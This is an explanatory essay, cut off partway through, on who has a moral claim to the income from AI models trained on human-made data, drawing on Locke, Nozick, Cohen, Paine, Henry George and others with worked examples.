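# Who has a rightful claim on the returns from AI trained on humanity's collective output

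## What is being claimed, and by whom

Companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI) train their models on text, images and code that billions of people made, usually for other purposes. Most of the income from these models goes to the firms that build them, the firms that supply chips and data centres, and the investors behind both. Some writers, philosophers and politicians hold that part of this income rightfully belongs to others, though they disagree about who. The companies and their defenders reply that a developer owes only the taxes and licence fees that any business owes.

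The claim is primarily moral. Courts are working out what copyright law allows, but they can only apply rights that already exist. The astrophysicist Williams, who regards AI training as a seizure of shared knowledge, writes in *AI and The Enclosure of the Scientific Commons* (2026), "That which is legal may still be unjust." Conversely, a developer may have broken a copyright rule and still owe the public at large nothing.

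### How a training corpus becomes a private model

The training corpus is the text, images, code and other human work that an AI model learns from. Much of it is gathered with crawlers, programs that visit and copy web pages. Developers then remove duplicates and junk and cut the text into tokens, fragments about the size of a short word.

Pretraining comes next. The model predicts the next token in a passage. A training algorithm compares the prediction with what the author wrote, then slightly adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that set how strongly its parts act on one another. After trillions of predictions, the model can handle grammar, facts, styles and programming languages. This stage takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey by more than 100 experts.

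The Allen Institute for AI, an American non-profit, publishes its training data along with its models, so it is unusually easy to see how they were made. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes pretraining on up to 5.9 trillion tokens, mostly crawled text with a large collection of academic papers. A further 100 billion tokens improved the model's mathematics, code and general knowledge. The larger version took about 56 days to train on 1,024 chips, which would cost about $2.75 million to rent. Leading models cost hundreds of millions of dollars to develop and are trained on more data. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) lists more than 10 trillion tokens of text, more than a billion images, and more than a million hours each of audio and video. Some of the web material dates back to March 2013.

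A model fresh from pretraining continues text well but follows instructions poorly, so developers refine it in post-training. They buy sample answers from skilled people, pay others to rate the model's own answers, and reward the model for solutions that a computer can check, as in mathematics or code. Hornstein and Weinberg reported in *Handshake, Mercor Revenue Surges on Demand for Human Contractors to Train AI* that Handshake, which recruits lawyers, doctors and PhD holders for this work, had reached nearly $1 billion in gross annualised revenue from it. Developers have therefore already paid some of the people who taught the model an agreed price, and the dispute is mostly about those they have not paid in this way.

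Developers also train on synthetic data, meaning text or images that other models produce. OpenAI used three of its earlier models to make material for GPT-6 Astra. Synthetic data mostly still derives from human work, but less directly. *It's All Training* (2026) describes models from the developer Pleias that were trained only on synthetic text and performed about as well as others of their size, but that text was generated from 58,698 Wikipedia articles. In his 2025 essay *Is it okay?*, the novelist Robin Sloan points out that the models writing the new material were themselves trained on the web, so "It's Everything, all the way down." The Pleias result suggests that the human-written source material can be far smaller than the whole web, at least for a small model. If that held for large models, fewer authors could trace a model back to their own work.

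After training, the developer holds a file of weights. Most leading developers keep that file on their own servers and sell access to it, although some, including the Allen Institute, let anyone download theirs. The web pages and books used in training remain available, so rivals can train on the same material. OpenAI and Anthropic, for example, both list Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, among their sources. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026), which covers its model Claude Opus 5, also lists licensed data, users' chats and "acquired physical texts".

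Outsiders know only in outline what AI models were trained on. European Union law requires developers to publish summaries of their training data, and enforcement began in August 2026. In *GPAI Training Transparency*, the Dublin research group AIAL counted 80 summaries and could find none for 46 other models. It gave OpenAI's summary a C+ for transparency and a D+ for usefulness. In an August 2026 post, *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing*, the group reported that no provider had named the specific websites it crawled. OpenAI's September document still lists only categories, such as patent repositories and community sites. Writers usually cannot find out whether a model learned from their work.

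### Returns, rent and non-rival goods

Returns from AI are the income that AI yields to model developers, their suppliers and their investors. If a subscriber pays $20 a month for a chatbot, the whole $20 counts as returns, divided among the developer, the chip maker and the owner of the data centre. The evening she saves on her tax form does not count, because that is a benefit to the user. Much of the argument is confused because one side is talking about the benefits and the other about the returns.

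Economic rent is income above the minimum needed to get someone to do the work or make the investment. A plumber who would come out for $80, but charges $200 because every other plumber in town is on holiday, earns $120 of rent. If investors would have financed a model for a return of 12% a year and they receive 30%, the difference is rent. In principle, a government can take rent without discouraging anyone, since the work would have gone ahead regardless. In practice, nobody can observe the minimum return investors would have accepted. Investors who back ten ventures and lose nine need a very large gain on the tenth, and an observer who looks only at the tenth will count their reward for risk as rent.

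A good is non-rival if one person can use it without leaving less for others. A bread recipe is non-rival, since a thousand people can bake from it at once, but a loaf is not. Training data are like the recipe, although Oderinwale and Kazlauskas (2025) add in *The Economics of AI Training Data* that use can still spoil them. For instance, exam questions that leak into a corpus no longer work as a test.

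### Three possible claimants

Identified authors have the most familiar claim. In *Collective ownership of AI*, the Swedish political theorist Furendal (2024) discusses Greg Rutkowski, a digital artist who had uploaded many fantasy images with full descriptions. Image generators learned a great deal from them, and by 2022 users noticed how often they imitated his style. A licence fee would address a complaint like his but do little for most people, because one ordinary person's data are worth almost nothing until they are combined with everybody else's. Furendal notes that most people who sell their data through firms set up to help them do so earn between $5 and $15 a month. Payment for data also often stops at a middleman. Of 24 major data deals that Oderinwale and Kazlauskas examined, seven paid the people who had created the material.

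The second group is the citizens of a state. Bernie Sanders, the US senator who wants the public to own half the stock of the largest AI companies, argues in a newspaper essay, *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies*, that AI rests on "the collective knowledge of humanity" and so its wealth must benefit humanity. The payments he proposes would go to Americans. The Institute for the Future of Work (IFOW) applies the same idea to Britain in *US politics is busy debating public AI ownership* (2026), which calls a public dividend important "given how these models were trained". But the training data came from every country with an internet connection, so a national claim needs a further reason, which Sanders does not give. The reason might be that only states can levy taxes, or that a state's schools, courts and power grids helped the companies grow.

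The broadest claim is on behalf of all humanity, including people who have never been online and people not yet born. Its advocates point out that each generation builds on knowledge it did not create. Furendal applies this even to the algorithms that developers invented, since those developers also drew on earlier generations' knowledge. A scheme that pays out all the returns today in effect excludes future people, who cannot yet collect a share.

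### Three grounds for a share

A claimant also needs a reason, and the reason largely determines the size of the share. One reason is payment for use. A songwriter receives a royalty when a bar plays her song, whether or not the bar has harmed her, and she has no say in how the bar is run. Under this reasoning, a person's share depends on what she contributed, so people who contributed nothing receive no share.

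Another basis for a claim is co-ownership. If four siblings inherit a house and rent it out, each is due a quarter of the rent, even if one of them did no upkeep. Furendal thinks this suits the training data better than individual authorship does. He treats the data as a digital commons, a shared resource that companies have fenced off for private profit. He concedes that the argument shows compensation is due but doesn't establish a case for public ownership, and that a tax funding cash grants might be enough.

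The last ground is need or harm. AI may displace workers, and it may also shrink the income-tax revenue that pays for unemployment benefits, since machines pay no income tax. This ground would hold even if a model had learned from nothing that humans wrote, so it does not depend on who contributed what. But it does not explain why AI companies in particular should pay, when a state could help the unemployed from general taxation. Furendal answers by combining it with co-ownership, so that displaced workers become part-owners collecting their due from the technology that replaced them. He presents this as a politically attractive story as much as a proof.

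A hypothetical case shows how much the choice matters. Suppose an American developer earns $100 of profit, the law requires all of it to go to claimants, which is far more than anyone seriously asks, and there are only four other people in the world. An engineer in Lisbon wrote the repair manuals the model was trained on. A nurse in Ohio wrote nothing and has a secure job. A call-centre worker, also in Ohio, lost her job to the model. A farmer in Malawi has never been online and is by far the poorest.

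| Ground | Engineer | Nurse | Call-centre worker | Farmer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment for use | $100 | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Co-ownership by Americans | $0 | $50 | $50 | $0 |
| Co-ownership by humanity | $25 | $25 | $25 | $25 |
| Harm | $0 | $0 | $100 | $0 |
| Need | $0 | $0 | $0 | $100 |

Depending on the claim, the engineer, without whom there would be no model, gets all of the $100, a quarter of it or nothing. The nurse gets money only as a co-owner. If the unborn count as co-owners too, somebody has to invest the $100 and pay out only the yield. At 4% a year, that gives each of the four people now alive one dollar a year, and the same to whoever comes after them.

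### Funds, dividends and equity levies

A sovereign wealth fund, a state-owned investment fund often financed by natural-resource income, does this on the scale of a country. Kuwait and Kiribati set up early examples in the 1950s with money from oil and phosphates, according to the British magazine Prospect. Norway's fund dates from 1990 and now manages well over $2 trillion, or more than $390,000 per citizen.

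In this report, a dividend is an equal cash payment from a common fund to every member of a public. Alaska pays one out of its oil wealth. The payments a company makes to its owners are called shareholder dividends. A state can have a fund without a dividend by spending the yield on schools or pensions.

An equity levy is a tax that companies pay in their own shares instead of cash. If a firm worth $1,000 has 100 shares and owes a 10% levy, its owners give the state ten shares and the firm's bank balance stays the same. Those ten shares would be worth $200 if the firm doubled in value and nothing if it failed, so the public takes on part of the risk along with part of the gain. A commentary from the Hoover Institution, a research centre at Stanford University, stresses how far this departs from the best-known funds. Norway filled its fund with petroleum revenue, and Canada's pension fund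 invests contributions from workers and employers, whereas Sanders would fill his through a compulsory transfer of ownership.

### The developers' case

A developer can argue that it took the risk, spending hundreds of millions of dollars before anyone knew whether the model would sell, while the people who now want a share of the gain did not offer to share the loss. It can also argue that it supplied the skill, since the web was open to everyone for decades before engineers worked out how to build such a model. Sloan grants the labour and ingenuity but calls the software and chips "empty vessels" without the data. If each side's contribution was useless without the other's, the developer's skill entitles it to a share of the income but does not by itself show that it should get all of it.

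Developers' most distinctive argument is that training leaves the corpus intact. Furendal, who does not share this view, compares data to a river and an AI company to the builder of a hydroelectric plant, who owns the electricity while the water flows on for anyone else who wants to build. Developers can add that website owners are free to refuse. OpenAI states that its crawler obeys robots.txt, a file in which a site can tell crawlers to stay away. This argument is weaker for older material, since nobody who ran a website in 2013 had reason to expect its use in AI training. Furendal makes a similar complaint about Stack Overflow, a forum for programmers whose users signed over their answers long before they had heard of training data.

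It is hard to say whether people owe anything for using a thing they leave intact, because ordinary cases point in opposite directions. Someone who slips into a half-empty cinema without a ticket leaves the film and the seats as they were, but most people would say he owes the price of a ticket. Someone who learns to cook from library books and then opens a restaurant owes the books' authors none of its income. Defenders of AI training liken the model to the cook. Sloan rejects the comparison because no reader could answer a million people at once. He still judges the leading language models "probably okay", because their uses go well beyond producing text that competes with the people who wrote the corpus.

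## Locke's proviso applied to training data

The English philosopher John Locke tried to explain in his *Second Treatise of Government* (1689) how a person could, without everyone's consent, come to own part of a world that God had given to mankind in common. Both sides of the dispute over AI training can find support in his chapter on property.

### Labour and its limits

Locke starts from the idea that each person owns his own body, and therefore his own labour. A man who gathers acorns under an oak joins his labour to them, and that makes them his. Locke argues that ownership must begin with the gathering, because if picking the acorns up did not make them his, cooking or eating them could not either. The man did not need everyone's consent, because people would have starved waiting for it. Locke applies the same reasoning to land, so a farmer owns as much as he can till and use.

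Locke says labour creates a property right only "where there is enough, and as good left in common for others", a condition called the Lockean proviso. Someone who leaves as much as others can use "does as good as take nothing at all". A man who drinks from a river injures nobody, because the others still have the whole river. Locke also forbids waste. A person may take only what he can use before it spoils, and if the fruit on his enclosed land rots, others may take the land. Money loosens this limit, since a farmer can sell his surplus for gold, which does not spoil.

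Locke argues that enclosing land can even leave other people with more. He estimates that an enclosed acre yields at least ten times as much as an uncultivated one, so a farmer who lives off ten enclosed acres instead of a hundred uncultivated ones gives ninety acres to mankind. An AI developer could make a similar argument about the web, because chatbots explain a great deal of its knowledge that most people could not find or follow before.

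Williams calls the enclosure of English common land theft, while granting that the villagers had been desperately poor and that the promised gains sometimes arrived. Between about 1600 and 1800, landowners fenced off fields where villagers had grazed animals and gathered firewood, and many of the displaced villagers went to work in the new factories. Locke would not have defended all of this either. He thought English commons existed by agreement, so nobody could fence off a part without the consent of the other commoners. He also thought the remainder would not be as good for them as the whole had been.

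Parts of the web look like an English common of this kind. For example, programmers who release code under the GNU General Public License let anyone modify it on condition that the modified version carries the same licence. On Locke's principles, a developer that trains on such code and keeps its model private has a weaker case than one that trains on Victorian novels, because the contributors had agreed on terms and it is at least doubtful that those terms allowed private models.

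### The simple reading

For material that is free to all, Locke's test looks easy to pass. Training leaves the corpus intact, whereas even the man in Locke's example who drinks from a river removes some water. The developer adds its own labour, and the resulting weights cannot rot. Locke's ban on waste might apply to a company that retires a model and lets nobody else use it, but that is a marginal case. On this reading, the developer owns the model outright and owes nobody anything.

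One difficulty is that most of the corpus has authors, who may own their works. The proviso is a condition on taking from the common, and it does not permit taking what someone already owns. If authors own their works in a sense that covers training, a developer needs their consent even when training leaves them no worse off. If they do not, the proviso applies to their works as it does to things nobody owns, such as language, facts, styles, methods and old books.

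It is also unclear how much a person's labour entitles him to. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, the American philosopher Robert Nozick (1974) defends private property but asks why a person who mixes what he owns with what he doesn't own should gain the second rather than lose the first. Someone who pours a can of tomato juice into the sea does not come to own the sea. If labour counts because it makes things more valuable, the labourer seems entitled only to the value he added. Nozick doubts that anyone can build a workable scheme on that idea. For AI, such a scheme would have to separate the value the engineers added from the value the corpus already had.

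### Nozick's weaker version

Nozick leaves the puzzle about labour unsolved and concentrates on how appropriation affects other people. They may lose the chance to appropriate something themselves, or they may lose the free use of something they used before. Nozick shows that a rule against both losses might make ownership impossible. Whoever takes the last free plot leaves the next person nothing to take, so the rule forbids it. But then the person before him took the last plot anyone was permitted to take, which the rule also forbids, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier owner back to the first farmer. Nozick therefore adopts a weaker rule, under which an appropriation fails only if it worsens the position of people who can no longer use the thing. Even then, the owner can make it legitimate by compensating them.

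Under Locke's proviso, nobody may take the only water hole in a desert and charge what he likes. The same applies to someone whose water hole is the only one left after the others dry up, even if he did not cause it. But a medical researcher who makes a new drug from common chemicals may set his own terms for selling it. Patients may die without the drug, but he has not deprived them of anything, because the chemicals are as easy to get as before. A developer that trains on public web pages looks much more like the researcher than the water hole's owner.

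Nozick treats patents similarly. An inventor takes nothing from people who would never have had the invention without him, but Nozick thinks someone who later invents the same thing independently should be free to use and sell it. He also suggests that a patent should last roughly as long as it would have taken someone else to come up with the idea. By that standard, no AI company could claim the general method of building a chatbot for long, because several reached it within a few years of one another. The same limit does not apply to the weights of a particular model, since a company that keeps its weights secret does not stop another from training its own.

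Nozick thought that a free market would practically never violate the proviso. He compared people's lives with a baseline of life without private property, which he took to be so poor that almost everyone now does better. He asked, "Lockean appropriation makes people no worse off than they would be how?" but admitted that he had not settled how to choose the baseline.

### Cohen's objection

The socialist philosopher G. A. Cohen (1986), in *Self-Ownership, World-Ownership, and Equality*, built his case against Nozick on that unanswered question. He imagined two people living off the same common land and used letters for their harvests, which the example below replaces with numbers.

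Ana harvests 10 bushels of wheat a year from the land and Ben harvests 8. Then Ana takes so much of the land that Ben cannot live off the rest, and she offers him 9 bushels a year to work for her. She organises the work well, so the total rises from 18 bushels to 26, and she keeps 17. Ben has one bushel more than before, so Nozick's proviso allows Ana to take the land.

| Situation | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|
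| Ana takes the land (what happened) | 17 | 9 |
| The land stays common | 10 | 8 |
| Ben takes the land and organises as well as Ana | 11 | 15 |
| Ben takes the land and organises better than Ana | 18 | 20 |
| They own it jointly and split the gain equally | 14 | 12 |

Nozick compares what happened only with the second row. Cohen sees no reason why Ben should accept that comparison, since Ben would have had 15 bushels if he had moved first and may have held back out of consideration for Ana. If Ben is the better organiser, even Ana would have done better under him, but Nozick's rule still lets her keep him off the land. She needs no talent of her own, because she could hire Ben to organise the work, pay him the same 9 bushels and keep 7 of the 8 bushels that his organising added. Authors who think that their writing supplied most of a model's value are in effect describing this version of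 the story.

The result in the last row depends on who owned the land at the start. Ana could take it if nobody owned it, but if she and Ben owned it jointly, he could refuse to let her fence it until she offered him a better deal, possibly an equal split. Nozick assumes that people may take unowned things. Cohen points out in *Nozick on Appropriation* that most people would not let anyone privatise the air, although nobody owns it.

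Cohen's objection is also a problem for people who want to use the proviso against AI companies. Under almost any arrangement, somebody would have done better under some reasonable alternative. Cohen accepts that a proviso that counted all these alternatives would almost certainly condemn every economic system, including socialism, and he recommends that we stop testing economic systems this way. A critic who agrees with him cannot use the proviso to single out OpenAI.

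### Three baselines for an illustrator

The choice of baseline makes a large difference to what an AI company would owe. Suppose, using invented figures, that an illustrator earned $50,000 a year before image generators arrived and now earns $35,000. AI also saves her $1,000 worth of time on paperwork, which brings her total to $36,000. Her pictures are in the training corpus, and nobody asked her permission. If developers had been required to buy licences, the generators would be slightly worse, and she would earn $38,000 from commissions and $500 in licence fees while still saving the $1,000. An accountant gets the same $1,000 benefit from AI and has lost no work. Some of her old forum posts are in the corpus, and a licence for them would have earned her $20.

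| Baseline | Illustrator's position in that world | Her loss | Accountant's loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| No generative AI | $50,000 | $14,000 | None; she gains $1,000 |
| Another company's AI, built on unlicensed work | $36,000 | $0 | $0 |
| AI built on licensed work | $39,500 | $3,500 | $20 |

Under the first baseline, the makers of every new technology would owe compensation to the people whose trades it shrinks. Photography displaced most painters, and hardly anyone thinks photographers owed them compensation. Nozick explicitly excludes such losses, so a seller has no complaint under the proviso when a new competitor worsens his position. But the competitor Nozick describes makes his goods from unowned materials, and the painters had contributed nothing to the camera. An image generator learned partly from the illustrators' own pictures.

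A developer would prefer the second baseline. The chapter *You Own Yourself and Nothing Else* uses a similar one, the nearest possible world in which the appropriator did not exist. If OpenAI had never existed, some other company would probably have trained a similar model, and the illustrator would be no better off. But every company can make this excuse by pointing to the others, just as a car thief could say that somebody else would have taken the car.

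If the baseline is a world with licensed AI, the illustrator's loss is whatever she missed because developers did not ask her permission. This baseline fits the authors' complaint best, but it assumes that developers should have asked. If training needs no more permission than reading does, there is no reason to use this baseline. The proviso cannot settle whether training needs permission, so authors need a separate argument that their rights extend to training.

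### Whether training needs permission

*AI Art is Theft* (Goetze, 2024) makes a Lockean argument about image generators. It starts from Locke's premise that people own their labour, so artists own the pictures their labour produced. A developer who trains on those pictures without permission is like a thief who steals a farmer's grain and bakes a cake with it. The thief's work does not make the cake his, because he had no right to the grain.

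Goetze calls this labour theft, to distinguish it from an art heist, in which the owner loses the painting, and from plagiarism, in which somebody takes credit for another's work. Human artists also learn from one another's pictures without asking, but Goetze argues that use without consent is what makes something theft, and that consent depends on custom. Artists who post their work online expect other artists to learn from it, but no custom covered the bulk collection of pictures to train a machine. Similarly, people who tell their friends on Facebook about their lives have not agreed to let advertisers use the information.

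The best reply to Goetze's comparison with stolen grain is that the artist still has her picture, unlike the farmer whose grain was taken. Once Goetze says the wrong lies in the missing consent, the comparison adds little, and it remains unclear why breaking a custom amounts to taking property. Customs also change. Anyone who posts a picture in 2026 can expect crawlers to collect it, so the argument seems to protect a picture posted in 2012 better than one posted now. Goetze could answer that expecting a burglary is not consenting to one, but that works only if artists already have a right to keep their pictures out of training, which is what the argument was meant to establish.

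Legal scholars have made related objections. *Between Copyright and Computer Science* (2024) criticises the Lockean idea that any unpaid use of a work is free-riding. Zemer argues in *The Making of a New Copyright Lockean* that Locke's wider writings allow for the public's part in creating new works, since every author draws on a shared pool of ideas. This view gives authors a weaker right than Goetze's argument requires, and it also weakens a developer's right to a model made from the same pool.

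Goetze makes a good case that developers wronged people who had shared their work under older expectations about how it would be used. It is harder to show that this wrong entitles those people to a percentage of the developers' income. Most people would think that someone who secretly copied a classmate's notes had wronged her, but not that he owed her part of his later salary.

Bozenhard (2026), in *Inspirational Responsibility, Intellectual Property, and AI Training*, looks for a right that would let authors restrict AI training without restricting human learning. The philosopher James McIntyre proposed that websites may decide which copying technologies they admit, as art galleries do when they forbid photography. Bozenhard objects that artists seldom own the sites where they show their work. Meta, for example, trains on public Instagram and Facebook posts going back to 2007, and artists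 who object would have to give up much of their audience.

Bozenhard's alternative is "inspirational responsibility." We can praise James Joyce for what he made of Homer, blame a plagiarist, and ask either for reasons, but we cannot do this with an AI model because it is not a person. Bozenhard concludes that we may restrict machine training and leave human learning alone, since creative life depends on people answering for how they use one another's work.

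But a company trains the model, and its staff chose the data, so they can answer for that choice just as a publisher answers for a plagiarised book. Bozenhard anticipates this and says that responsibility may then be spread across so many people that there is too much of it instead of too little. That does not seem a serious obstacle, since we routinely hold companies responsible for the joint work of thousands of employees. Bozenhard also leaves open what property right would follow. Even a successful version of the argument would give authors a right to refuse, which they could sell, but nothing to people who had made no work to withhold.

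### Harms that do not depend on permission

Some critics say AI has made people worse off whether or not training required consent. Pasquale, Malone and Ting (2025), in *Copyright, Learnright, and Fair Use*, list lost sales, fewer clicks and displaced workers among the possible harms, and propose a new right for authors over AI training. Goetze's evidence of harm to artists is mostly testimony and forecasts. Rutkowski, the fantasy artist whose style image generators learned to imitate, and others report less interest in their commissioned work. Jeffrey Katzenberg, a co-founder of DreamWorks Animation, has said AI might soon replace up to 90% of jobs in animation. These reports make a loss plausible but do not establish its size, which under the proviso determines how much is owed.

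The harm that fits Nozick's rule best is damage to the commons itself. Suppose programmers start asking a chatbot instead of a forum, and the forum gets fewer visitors and fewer fresh answers until it closes or requires a login. Even people who never contributed to it would then be worse off, because they would lose a resource they had used freely.

Huang and Siddarth (2023), in *Generative AI and the Digital Commons*, warned that models might degrade the commons on which they depend. Noroozian (2025), in *Generative AI and the Future of the Digital Commons*, adds that developers treat the commons as inexhaustible, although maintaining it takes a great deal of labour. Part of that labour is checking contributions, as reviewers do for journals and maintainers do for free software. Williams argues that a flood of poor machine-made contributions, or "slop spam", undermines the social systems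 that sustain a commons.

A defender of Nozick would call the forum's decline ordinary competition, since its visitors left because they preferred something else and had no duty to keep answering strangers' questions. This reply is good as long as other open sources survive. If they did not, the case would start to resemble Nozick's example of a desert where all the water holes but one have dried up. Nozick holds that the owner of the last hole may not charge whatever he likes, even if he did nothing to dry up the others, unless his hole survived because of special precautions he took. A developer that had saved copies of the vanished sites might claim this exception, but its claim would be weak if it had helped cause their disappearance.

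Companies could remedy this kind of damage without paying individuals. Huang and Siddarth suggest that AI companies contribute high-quality data to the commons, and a company could also pay for a forum's servers and moderators. How much it owed would depend on how much of the forum's decline AI had caused, since forums also lose users to social media and to one another.

Restrictions on competitors are a weaker ground for a claim under the proviso. A developer might buy exclusive rights to a newspaper's archive, or forbid its customers to train competing models on its model's answers. Nozick holds that someone who may not take all the drinkable water in the world may not buy it all either. Buying the rights to one newspaper's archive comes nowhere near that, and the archive was never held in common. Nobody could use the model's answers before the model existed, so a ban on some uses of them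 leaves nobody below Nozick's baseline.

The proviso differs most from ordinary concern in how it treats job losses. A call-centre worker who loses her job to a chatbot may be far worse off, but Nozick's rule does not count harm that comes through competition. Goetze admits that the proviso does not apply directly, because training does not use up the pictures, but argues that image generators fail to leave enough and as good "by suffocating the competition". Goetze supports this with the work of John Rawls, an American philosopher who held that income and opportunity should be equal unless an inequality benefits the worst off. His principle may be a good reason to help the call-centre worker, but like any claim based on need or harm, it does not depend on what the chatbot was trained on.

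### Compensation or an equal share

The proviso therefore supports compensating people whom AI has left worse off, and the amount depends on their losses, not on the companies' income. Williams complains that only a few billion dollars are likely to go to the people who built the commons, most of it from Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement over books, while AI companies hope for revenues in the trillions. This comparison is irrelevant under the proviso. The settlement would more than cover losses of $1 billion, however rich the companies became, but if the losses came to $1 trillion, the companies would owe that much even if they never made a profit.

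The French socialist Charles Fourier argued that civilisation had taken away people's freedom to gather, graze and hunt, so society owed everyone a guaranteed minimum. Nozick answered that it owed compensation only to those for whom civilisation was a net loss. By the same reasoning, the accountant, who gains from AI, is owed nothing, or at most her $20. The offline farmer in Malawi, though poor, has lost nothing and would also get nothing.

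The case for giving everyone an equal share also has to assume that the corpus, or the knowledge behind it, belonged to everyone jointly before developers used it. As joint owners, people could demand a share of the returns in exchange for their consent, even if AI would leave them better off without one. Nozick notes that believers in collective property must also explain where the group's rights come from, and why its members have them and others do not. Left-libertarians, who accept self-ownership but claim an equal share of natural resources for each person, can answer that nobody made the land. People did make the training corpus, so that answer does not automatically apply to it.

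## Common ownership of land and of inherited knowledge

To justify giving everyone an equal share of the returns from AI, one has to show that people can jointly own something most of them did not make. Writers on land developed an argument for this in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries, and others later extended it to knowledge. The extension is harder to defend because knowledge, unlike land, is made by people.

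### Paine's ground rent

In *Agrarian Justice* (1797), addressed to the government of revolutionary France, Thomas Paine argued that the earth in its natural state was the common property of the human race. Farmers came to own the land they cleared and ploughed because their work could not be separated from the soil. Paine thought they were entitled only to the value they had added, so every owner of cultivated land owed the community a "ground-rent" for the soil itself.

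Locke used the tenfold yield of enclosed land to defend the farmer who fenced it. Paine also thought that cultivation multiplied the land's value by ten, but he put everyone else's natural inheritance at a tenth of all property. He proposed collecting that tenth when an owner died, which he considered the least troublesome time. Distant heirs would pay a second tenth, because society had a stronger claim when the dead left no children. He based his calculations on the prime minister's estimate that England's property was worth £1.3 billion, and he assumed that all of it passed to new owners every thirty years.

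| Paine's yearly sums for England | Amount |
|---|---|
| Property passing at death | £43.33 million |
| 10% of the £30 million going to direct heirs | £3.00 million |
| 20% of the £13.33 million going to others | £2.67 million |
| Income of the fund | £5.67 million |
| £10 each to 400,000 people aged 50 or over | £4.00 million |
| £15 each to 90,000 people turning 21 | £1.35 million |
| Left over for younger blind and disabled people | £0.32 million |

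Paine wrote that a young couple with £15 each could buy a cow and the tools to farm a few acres. He insisted on paying rich and poor alike, since the money replaced an inheritance that everyone had lost: "It is not charity but a right". But he expected a tenth of the 21-year-olds to decline it.

Paine proposed a levy on all property, not only land, so he needed a further justification. He argued that a man alone on an island could never become rich. Whatever people accumulate beyond what their own hands produce comes from living in society, so they owe part of it back. This reasoning could apply to an AI company. But Paine also held that "artificial" property, meaning the things people invent, could not be shared equally because people do not contribute equally to it. A developer could quote that passage in reply.

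The American journalist Henry George applied common ownership only to land. In *Progress and Poverty* (1879) he proposed that the state take the whole rental value of land every year and abolish all other taxes. Suppose a woman buys a city lot for $10,000 and leaves it empty while the city builds a railway station next door. If the lot is then worth $100,000, her neighbours created the gain, and George would let the public collect it. If she builds a house on the lot, he would leave the house untaxed.

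George's reasoning depends on scarcity. Nobody can make another lot beside the station, so whoever holds it keeps everyone else out. He accepted copyright, which protects an author's labour on one book, but rejected patents because they stop people from using discoveries that he thought should be open to all. On this view, a developer that learns from public knowledge and leaves it public would owe no rent. George's argument applies better to the scarce things AI companies use, such as building sites with a large electricity supply.

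### Equal shares and basic needs

In *An Essay on Rights* (1994), the Canadian left-libertarian philosopher Hillel Steiner proposed a global fund to give everyone an equal share of the value of natural resources. People who hold more than their share would pay into the fund, and people who hold less would draw on it. Steiner also included the property of the dead in what would be shared. He thought the dead have no rights and so cannot pass anything on, which means that what they owned becomes unowned again.

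Even if the argument for common ownership of land extends to the works of dead authors, an equal share matters only where one person's taking leaves less for the others. If a developer copies all of Dickens, everyone else can still do the same, so the developer has not exceeded its share.

In *Libertarianism Without Inequality* (2003), the American philosopher Michael Otsuka rewrote Locke's proviso so that people may take unowned things only if they leave everyone else able to acquire an equally good share. He judged a share by how well its holder could live on it, so a disabled person who needs more to live equally well could claim more. His rule avoids Cohen's objection to Nozick, since nobody could take most of the land and offer the others slightly better wages. But when applied to training data, it has the same problem as Steiner's, because every newcomer can use the whole corpus.

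The Harvard philosopher Mathias Risse reached a more modest conclusion in *On Global Justice* (2012). He argued that humanity owns the earth in common, since nobody made it and everyone needs it to survive, but that this gives each person only an equal opportunity to meet basic needs from it, not an equal share. Under such a rule, the farmer in Malawi would have a claim if he could not feed his family, while the nurse in Ohio would have none because her job is secure.

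Risse also wrote of an "intellectual common" of ideas, and he would allow exclusive rights over inventions only as far as they compensate inventors and encourage them to invent. This view could justify limits on what an AI company may keep to itself, but it would not by itself justify a dividend.

### From land to knowledge

C. H. Douglas, a British engineer, argued that inherited knowledge gave people a claim to cash payments. In *Social Credit* (1924), he observed that Victorian economists had traced all wealth to land, labour and capital, so the owners of these could claim everything produced. He added a fourth factor, the "progress of the industrial arts", which he thought now multiplied output far more than the other three. He considered it a legacy from countless people, most of them dead and many forgotten. He concluded that the whole community had inherited it, and that its members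 were therefore the chief owners of what industry produced.

Douglas wanted the state to pay every citizen an equal national dividend. A government in Alberta later tried to do this and failed. In his chapter, Douglas also blames the ideas of reward and value on the "Semitic structure of society". This is an example of the antisemitism throughout his work, but his argument about inheritance does not depend on it. His present-day followers have extended that argument to AI. Social Credit Views, one of their publications, describes automation as the product of millennia of language, mathematics and logic, and calls every citizen a "Co-Heir".

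Herbert Simon, a Nobel laureate in economics and one of the founders of AI research, estimated how much inherited knowledge and skills contribute to income. He compared average incomes in rich and poor countries and attributed most of the gap to "social capital", chiefly stored knowledge and the skill of running organisations and governments, rather than to laziness. He found it hard to believe that social capital produced less than about 90% of income in a country like the United States. He argued that, in moral terms, a flat income tax of 90% would return that wealth to its real owners.

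Simon settled for a 70% income tax. About half of the revenue would pay for all government programmes, and the rest would give each inhabitant about $8,000 a year. People would keep 30% of their income, which he reckoned was three times what they had earned by themselves.

The American political economist Gar Alperovitz and Lew Daly develop the same idea in their book *Unjust Deserts* (2008). They note that an hour of American work produces about fifteen times as much as in 1870, although people are no cleverer and work no harder. They attribute the difference to accumulated knowledge, citing the work of the economist Robert Solow.

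Solow's method, growth accounting, divides the growth in output per hour into two parts:

growth in output per hour = (capital's share of income × growth in capital per hour) + residual

If capital receives a third of all income, and both capital per hour and output per hour grow by 3% a year, machines and buildings account for one percentage point of the growth in output. The other two points are the residual, which no measured input explains. Solow found that capital accounted for less than 13% of the growth in output per hour in the United States from 1909 to 1949. He attributed the rest, nearly 88%, to technical change "in the broadest sense".

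The residual is weaker support than it looks. It covers everything that raises output except additional capital and hours, including schooling that living people paid for and research that living people did. It also measures growth over a period, which does not determine how to divide this year's income between knowledge and the people using it.

Simon's comparison has a similar fault. Suppose a baker makes ten loaves an hour with a good recipe and one without it. By Simon's test, the recipe produced nine of the ten loaves. But there would be no loaves without the baker, so by the same test she produced all ten, and the two contributions add up to nineteen. The comparison shows that inherited knowledge is indispensable, but it cannot fix anybody's share at 90%.

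### The argument in steps

Without the percentages, the argument for a public share of AI income runs roughly as follows.

1. AI companies could earn almost nothing without knowledge that earlier generations produced, much of which is in the training corpus.
2. No living person made this inherited knowledge, so none deserves its benefits more than any other.
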